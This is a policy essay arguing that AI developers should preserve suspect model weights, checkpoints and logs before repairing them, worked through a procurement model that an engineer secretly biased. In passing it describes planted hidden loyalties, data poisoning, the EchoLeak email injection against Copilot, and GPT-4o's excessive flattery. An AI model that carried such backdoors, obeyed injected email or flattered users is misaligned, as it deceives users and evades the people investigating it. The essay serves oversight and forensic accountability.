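If the procurement developer overwrites Monday's weights on Friday, it probably breaks no law written for AI, and a court is unlikely to penalise it unless it should already have expected a lawsuit. Regulators could change this by requiring developers to keep a suspect model before they repair it. The case for such a duty has five premises:

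1. Repairing a model can destroy material evidence, meaning evidence that could change an investigator's conclusion.
2. The public has an interest in that evidence.
3. Present law does not reliably secure it.
4. Developers may have something to gain from losing it.
5. The burden of keeping it is proportionate.

The public interest in preserving evidence and the burden of doing so vary greatly between models, so the argument could justify a duty for some developers but not others.

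### Whether repair destroys anything that matters

The largest companies probably never train over their only copy of a trillion-parameter model, so a duty to preserve it would add little to what they already do. It is less safe to assume that developers will keep a small adapter, a copy held by a hosting provider, or the versions between two releases, which seem unnecessary once a rollback has worked.

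Investigators need a model's weights to test explanations, including the developer's own. This is a reply to the better objection that weights rarely identify a culprit, so losing them may not matter much. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the flattery. To check that, somebody would have to apply the changes to the pre-update version, separately and then together.

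Nobody suspects sabotage in that case, and OpenAI had its own records to work from. An outsider with only a repaired model would find it much harder to explain a change that somebody had tried to hide.

### Why outsiders have a stake

If a developer finds and fixes a flaw in a small firm's internal chatbot before anyone is hurt, it seems fair to call the flaw a private matter. That claim is much less persuasive for the procurement model, because the losing bidders don't know they have anything to complain about.

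Preserved evidence could also help other developers. An attacker who poisons public code repositories may affect every model trained on them, and the first company to find the trigger could save the others months of searching. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data through its Copilot assistant, the public advisories described what had happened but not how or why the model had obeyed the email. Ezell and colleagues think investigators would need the detailed logs, the model's reasoning and a record of the later patch to find out. Without those, another company with an email assistant would have to guess whether it had the same weakness.

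Hoefer adds that a good factual record helps insurers learn which controls reduce risk and helps courts tell a foreseeable failure from a new one. An investigator can examine the model in private and publish the findings, so the model itself doesn't have to be published.

### Whether existing law and good practice are enough

Existing rules together provide several ways to preserve evidence. A careful lawyer would advise a litigation hold, the FBI could send the hosts a preservation request, and the EU's AI Office could order some companies to retain data. But these protections depend on either a foreseeable lawsuit or an official who knows about the problem. They are weakest in the days when only the developer suspects a compromise, which is also when the product team wants to repair the model.

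Perhaps good practice already fills that gap. OpenAI encrypted and restricted its prototype after the Hugging Face intrusion before any state had publicly asked it to, and Anthropic still had the transcripts it needed to find its own incidents. A company attacked by an outsider usually wants to know who did it. There is also no well-known case of an AI developer overwriting a backdoored model to frustrate an investigation. The closest case is OpenAI's clean-up of its agents' messages in early July, when the staff responsible did not yet understand what they were clearing. That is a reason to worry about evidence being lost by mistake, but it is weak evidence of deliberate destruction.

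OpenAI also acted under exceptional public attention, which a small company with an odd audit result would not face. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) says that developers' voluntary reporting is not consistent or sufficient across the industry. LawAI reaches a similar conclusion and calls for mandatory reporting backed by powers to investigate. Both criticize reporting, which is only indirectly relevant to whether companies keep old weights.

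A developer could promise in its published safety framework to copy suspect weights before repairing them, and METR (2026) notes that such commitments are legally binding under the US state laws. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A developer that never made the copy could easily keep this from being discovered through any of them.

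Voluntary preservation is probably enough when an outsider attacks a large developer and the attack becomes public. It offers much less protection if the developer is small or the culprit runs the company.

### Whether a duty would stop developers from looking

Developers have a financial incentive to lose evidence. In the earlier example of a bidder's lawsuit, losing the weights left the developer $3.8 million better off, even after it paid for extra expert work. But a preservation duty could strengthen developers' incentive not to find problems in the first place, since finding one would create evidence they must keep.

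An audit pays for itself, from the developer's point of view, if

p(B − E) > C

where p is the chance that the audit finds a real compromise, B is what the developer saves by catching it early, E is the extra legal cost it expects from keeping the evidence, and C is the cost of the audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 2%, B is $5 million and C is $50,000. If there is no duty and E is zero, the audit brings in an expected $100,000, twice its cost. If a duty raises E to $3 million, the expected benefit falls to $40,000 and the developer does better by cancelling the audit. The tipping point is $2.5 million. After the cancellation there is no suspicion, no snapshot and nothing to investigate.

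Storage costs hardly matter in this calculation. The legal exposure does the damage, and it could easily run to millions.

Lawmakers can reduce the expected legal cost, E, for companies that report promptly. If E fell from $3 million to $2 million, the audit would be worth $60,000 and would again pay for itself. Lawmakers can also require audits. Illinois already requires an annual independent audit, which would help if auditors tested the models as well as reading the paperwork.

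Another remedy is to let outsiders trigger the duty. Companies that sign Europe's code of practice must already monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). If a replicated outside report triggered the duty, a developer could not avoid it by cancelling its own audits.

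These measures weaken the objection but do not fully answer it. If lawmakers imposed the preservation duty without protecting those who report promptly or requiring any audits, investigators might well end up with less evidence than they have now.

### Whether the burden is proportionate

#### Delay

At one gigabyte per second, copying Monday's weights takes about 33 minutes, and the developer can stop serving the model before copying starts. But a rule that required copying all 64 full checkpoints would take more than ten days to follow at that speed, and the product team could reasonably refuse to wait. Those checkpoints are already in storage, so the rule should let the developer lock them where they are and copy only the files that the repair would change.

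Security Magazine reports that a joint government cybersecurity advisory lists two common mistakes: repairing affected systems too early, because the intruder may notice and change tactics, and failing to preserve logs. The advice about early repairs applies to an intruder who has swapped the weights at a host. It might also apply to the engineer, who could start deleting messages after seeing the model disappear. But it doesn't justify leaving customers exposed to a harmful model while investigators watch.

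Some emergencies leave no time to copy the evidence. If an agent is attacking a hospital's network and only cutting the power will stop it, the developer should cut the power. Like the aviation rule, an exception for such cases should allow evidence to be lost only to the extent that safety requires. The developer should also record what it lost and why.

#### Theft

Keeping a compromised model is risky, but the risk a preservation rule adds depends on what other copies exist. While the developer and both hosts still have live copies of the procurement model, one more encrypted copy on an unplugged drive adds little risk. If the developer would otherwise have deleted the model everywhere, the encrypted copy is the only one left, and the rule creates all of the remaining risk.

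This is a serious drawback, and for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, it might outweigh the benefit of a long retention period. A regulator should be able to approve early destruction once investigators have run the tests they need. It should also be wary of storing every large developer's suspect models in one place, because the archive would attract well-funded thieves. If the models were kept as separate encrypted copies with divided keys, thieves would have to break in many times to get them all.

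#### Trade secrets

Preserving a model doesn't disclose it, because the developer can keep the sealed copy on its own premises and let investigators with legal authority examine it there. Disclosure starts when others get access, a problem legislators have already dealt with for incident reports. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires officials to weigh the risk to trade secrets before sharing them with other parts of government. New York also exempts its reports, and IRMI notes that the state's annual summaries must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

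An exemption for reports would not cover a sealed model, so a preservation law would need its own. The law would also need to address lawsuits, because a competitor that sues the developer can ask for the preserved copy, and the judge will have to decide how much to reveal. Courts already make such decisions about source code in patent cases, imperfectly but well enough that software companies still litigate.

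#### Cost

Storing the full set of evidence for the procurement model would cost about $4,200 a month, or about 0.014% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 million a day. The weights alone from all 64 checkpoints would cost $2,560 a month at the price used earlier. If the developer trained on 20 trillion tokens at about four bytes each, the training data would take up 80 terabytes and cost another $1,600. A year of the procurement product's own conversation logs would add about $30.

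The larger burden is on privacy, because the logs contain other people's conversations. A proportionate rule would therefore require developers to preserve only the affected product's logs and let them delete the rest on their normal schedule.

### What reformers have proposed

LaRoche identifies the gap most directly. He complains that the state laws don't specify what evidence to keep, but this leaves open what that evidence should include. A legislature could respond by requiring developers to keep logs and documents while still letting them overwrite the weights.

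*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the most detailed list of what to keep. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete records of the inputs and outputs of each part of an agent for a default period, and extend that period if an investigation needs more time. They would keep logs longer where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. They also want a change log for every new model version, describing its data and training methods.

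For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators secure access to the same model version that was running at the time. A developer can't provide that access if it has overwritten the version, yet their proposal doesn't ask developers to retain the weights. They acknowledge that, without regulation, the proposal would depend on companies adopting it voluntarily.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) support letting companies design their own safety practices while government checks the results. In their summary, they call on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. More informative reports would help, but the summary includes no call to keep the affected weights, and officials can't re-test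 a model from a description of it. As a modest first step, Cal OES could invite developers to include the suspect file's hash in their reports and state whether a copy exists.

LawAI's separate proposal for California, that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years, comes closer to a general duty. Much would depend on the definition of an incident, and the state's current one would not cover the procurement model's favouritism. In *Investigation of Large Language Models, GenAI and Proprietary AI Systems*, Scanlon (2026) stresses preparing to preserve evidence before anything goes wrong, and wants regulators to make sure that investigators can examine AI systems at all. That is a good principle for a preservation rule, but legislators would still have to specify the files and deadlines.

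### The choices a rule has to make

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and groups the design choices for reporting systems under seven headings, including enforcement, anonymity and what happens after a report. Regulators writing a preservation rule would face some of the same choices. They would also have to decide what must be kept, who holds it and when the holder may destroy it.

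**Trigger.** The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for large AI developers, argues that not every anomaly, near miss or false positive should require a formal report. This is reasonable because reports take up officials' time and may damage reputations. Preservation can start earlier because making a copy does not imply that anyone did something wrong. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* proposes securing evidence when a company can justifiably say only that something anomalous has happened. A rule could therefore require a snapshot after a listed event, such as an unexplained audit finding, and a report once there is a credible indication of tampering.

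**Covered firms.** The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations would probably exclude the procurement model, although public money may depend on its rankings. A better rule would also cover smaller models used for consequential decisions, such as awarding contracts or screening job applicants, but exempt hobbyists and most research. Hosts need a separate duty that begins when they receive a notice identifying the file. Who should do what is still unsettled, and NIST lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

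A preservation rule should list the weights, earlier checkpoints, training data and exact training settings, because a developer told to keep "relevant evidence" might save emails but delete checkpoints.

**Duration and release.** A fixed period is easy to follow but can expire before anyone understands the attack. An open-ended duty avoids this, but an overworked agency might forget the case and leave the developer storing a dangerous model for years. A rule could require the agency to renew the duty every six months and answer any request for release within 30 days. If the favouritism turned out to be ordinary bias, the developer could then delete the conversations quickly and the weights soon afterwards.

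Preserving the evidence should not give anyone a general right to examine it. Investigators should have to explain which files they need and examine them on a machine with no outside connection. An agency may also need to hire experts. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators with access to confidential data may not be able to analyse it in depth.

**Sanctions.** A $1 million fine would still leave the developer in the lawsuit example $2.8 million better off for losing the weights. If regulators discovered only half of such losses, the fine would have to exceed $7.6 million to make losing the weights unprofitable on average. Fines linked to turnover, like those in the EU AI Act, could reach that level. A regulator could also presume in its own proceedings that missing evidence was unfavourable to the developer, unless the developer credibly explained how it disappeared. Penalties for honest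 mistakes should be much milder so that security staff don't become afraid to handle the files.

A company that preserves the evidence and reports quickly should face lower penalties, and claimants should not be able to use its first report against it in court. This protection shouldn't cover the underlying files, since claimants may need them to prove their losses. It also shouldn't give immunity for the tampering, because an executive who had planted a hidden loyalty in the model could then escape liability by reporting it first.

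### Three possible rules

These choices could produce a cheap minimal rule, a fuller middle rule, or a system of outside custody:

| | Minimal rule | Middle rule | Outside custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed event | A listed event or reasonable suspicion | The same, if a suspect may control the archive or a regulator orders a transfer |
| Covered firms | Commercial developers, and hosts after notice | Developers of large models or models used for consequential decisions, and their hosts after notice | The same as the middle rule |
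| Material | Suspect weights, running configuration and a hash | Also earlier checkpoints, training data and settings, and related logs | The same as the middle rule |
| Emergency exception | Stop the harm first, then copy what remains | The same, with a written record of any loss | The same as the middle rule |
| Duration | 90 days | Until release, with a review every six months | Until release, with a review every six months |
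| Custody | Developer or host | Developer, with the hash and a share of the key held outside | An independent custodian |
| Access | Existing legal process | Authorised investigators at the developer's premises | Authorised investigators at the custodian's secure site |
| Sanctions | A fixed fine | A fine linked to turnover and an adverse presumption | The same, plus personal penalties for blocking the transfer |
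| Prompt reporters | No fine for an honest mistake | Lower fines and a protected first report | The same as the middle rule |
| Storage for the procurement model | About $40 a month | About $4,200 a month | About $4,200 a month, plus secure premises and staff |

The minimal rule is attractive because almost any company could follow it. It would let an investigator check whether Monday's model had favoured one bidder. Comparing the developer's file with each host's would also help reveal swapped weights. But the 300 examples could be lost, and if a bidder first complained in the fourth month, the model might be gone too.

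The middle rule would preserve the evidence for all four explanations in the procurement case. It works less well against an executive who can order staff to access the archive, because the outside hash would reveal a substituted or missing file but couldn't restore the original.

Outside custody solves that problem, but somebody has to build a secure site, pay people to run it and accept responsibility for very dangerous files. Transferring every suspect model would be excessive when most alarms are false. The middle rule is the better default, with models transferred only when there is a specific reason to distrust the people holding the archive. The minimal rule is probably enough for small developers that fine-tune public models for ordinary uses.

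### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators who might help with a preservation rule. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

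Such assessors would make good witnesses. An assessor could choose which live machine to check, compute the hash independently, watch the staff seal the copy and keep a record of the hash. The assessor could also hold one share of the key. This would take an evening and require no new building. It would address the concern that the suspect had chosen which file to preserve, at least if the assessor could pick the machine without the suspect's help.

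The agreements would first need to include evidence preservation in each assessor's scope. They should also prevent the company from redacting or delaying a notice to the regulator that a seal exists or that somebody has broken it. Finally, they should deny assessors permission to change the weights, because assessors with employee-like access could otherwise become suspects in a later investigation.

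They are less suitable as custodians of the full model. A small non-profit would have to defend a very valuable file against professional thieves, and it might depend on the developer for access or computing power. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR ran the analysis on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. That doesn't show that its findings were biased, but someone investigating a suspected secret loyalty would want to use a different company's model.

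The $400,000 bill would cover nearly eight years of storage under the middle rule in the procurement case. A regulator that required companies to keep evidence would therefore also need a budget for examining it, which is the larger expense.

Most developers have no embedded assessors. An outside law firm could witness the procurement developer's copy. California may provide another option, because SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028.

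### The procurement case under the middle rule

On Monday afternoon the auditors find that the model favours one company. The rule lists an unexplained preference for an undisclosed party as a trigger, so the duty to preserve evidence begins without anyone having to accuse the engineer. The auditors send the finding to both the developer and the regulator, in case an executive at the developer would prefer to ignore it.

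The developer stops sending bids to the model. Staff test an older version by swapping the company names in a few hundred past bids, and find no favouritism. If that version had shown the same favouritism, the purchasing departments would have had to rank bids by hand for a few days, which would have been annoying but possible.

By early evening, security staff have suspended deletion and locked the checkpoints, training data and logs. Both hosts have received a notice with the suspect file's hash. One reports a mismatch because it converted the weights to suit its hardware. It keeps the converted file and a record of the conversion. At 18:40 two security officers start copying the weights and the running configuration from the first host, and they finish at about 19:15. They check the copy's hash, seal the copy and send the hash to the regulator. By 20:15 the outside law firm has the encrypted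 drive. The head of security, the law firm and an independent evaluator each hold one share of the key.

The product team can start its repair that night on a separate copy under a new name. Nothing it does there can affect the sealed copy.

On Tuesday the developer finds the 300 examples through the access log. It now has a credible indication of tampering, so it reports the matter and extends the hold to the engineer's laptop and messages. It restricts the engineer's access without naming a culprit. The platform host has already paused its 30-day deletion schedule.

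Investigators then use duplicates of the evidence to test whether the examples caused the favouritism. They train one copy of a clean checkpoint on the full fine-tuning dataset and another on the dataset without those examples. Meanwhile, the product team trains on corrective examples and checks the new model with company names swapped. It also tries bids with unusual wording, in case the first repair hid the preference instead of removing it.

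Suppose an executive asks to delete the old checkpoints because the team has settled on a fix. Under the rule, security staff would have to refuse, but they could give the executive a form to ask the regulator for permission to delete them. The regulator would need a better reason than a wish to clear out old files.

The repaired model goes live on Friday if it passes its tests. If it fails, the launch is delayed because the repair didn't work, and the older version stays in service over the weekend. The investigators may still need weeks to find out what the engineer did, but the product team doesn't have to wait for them.
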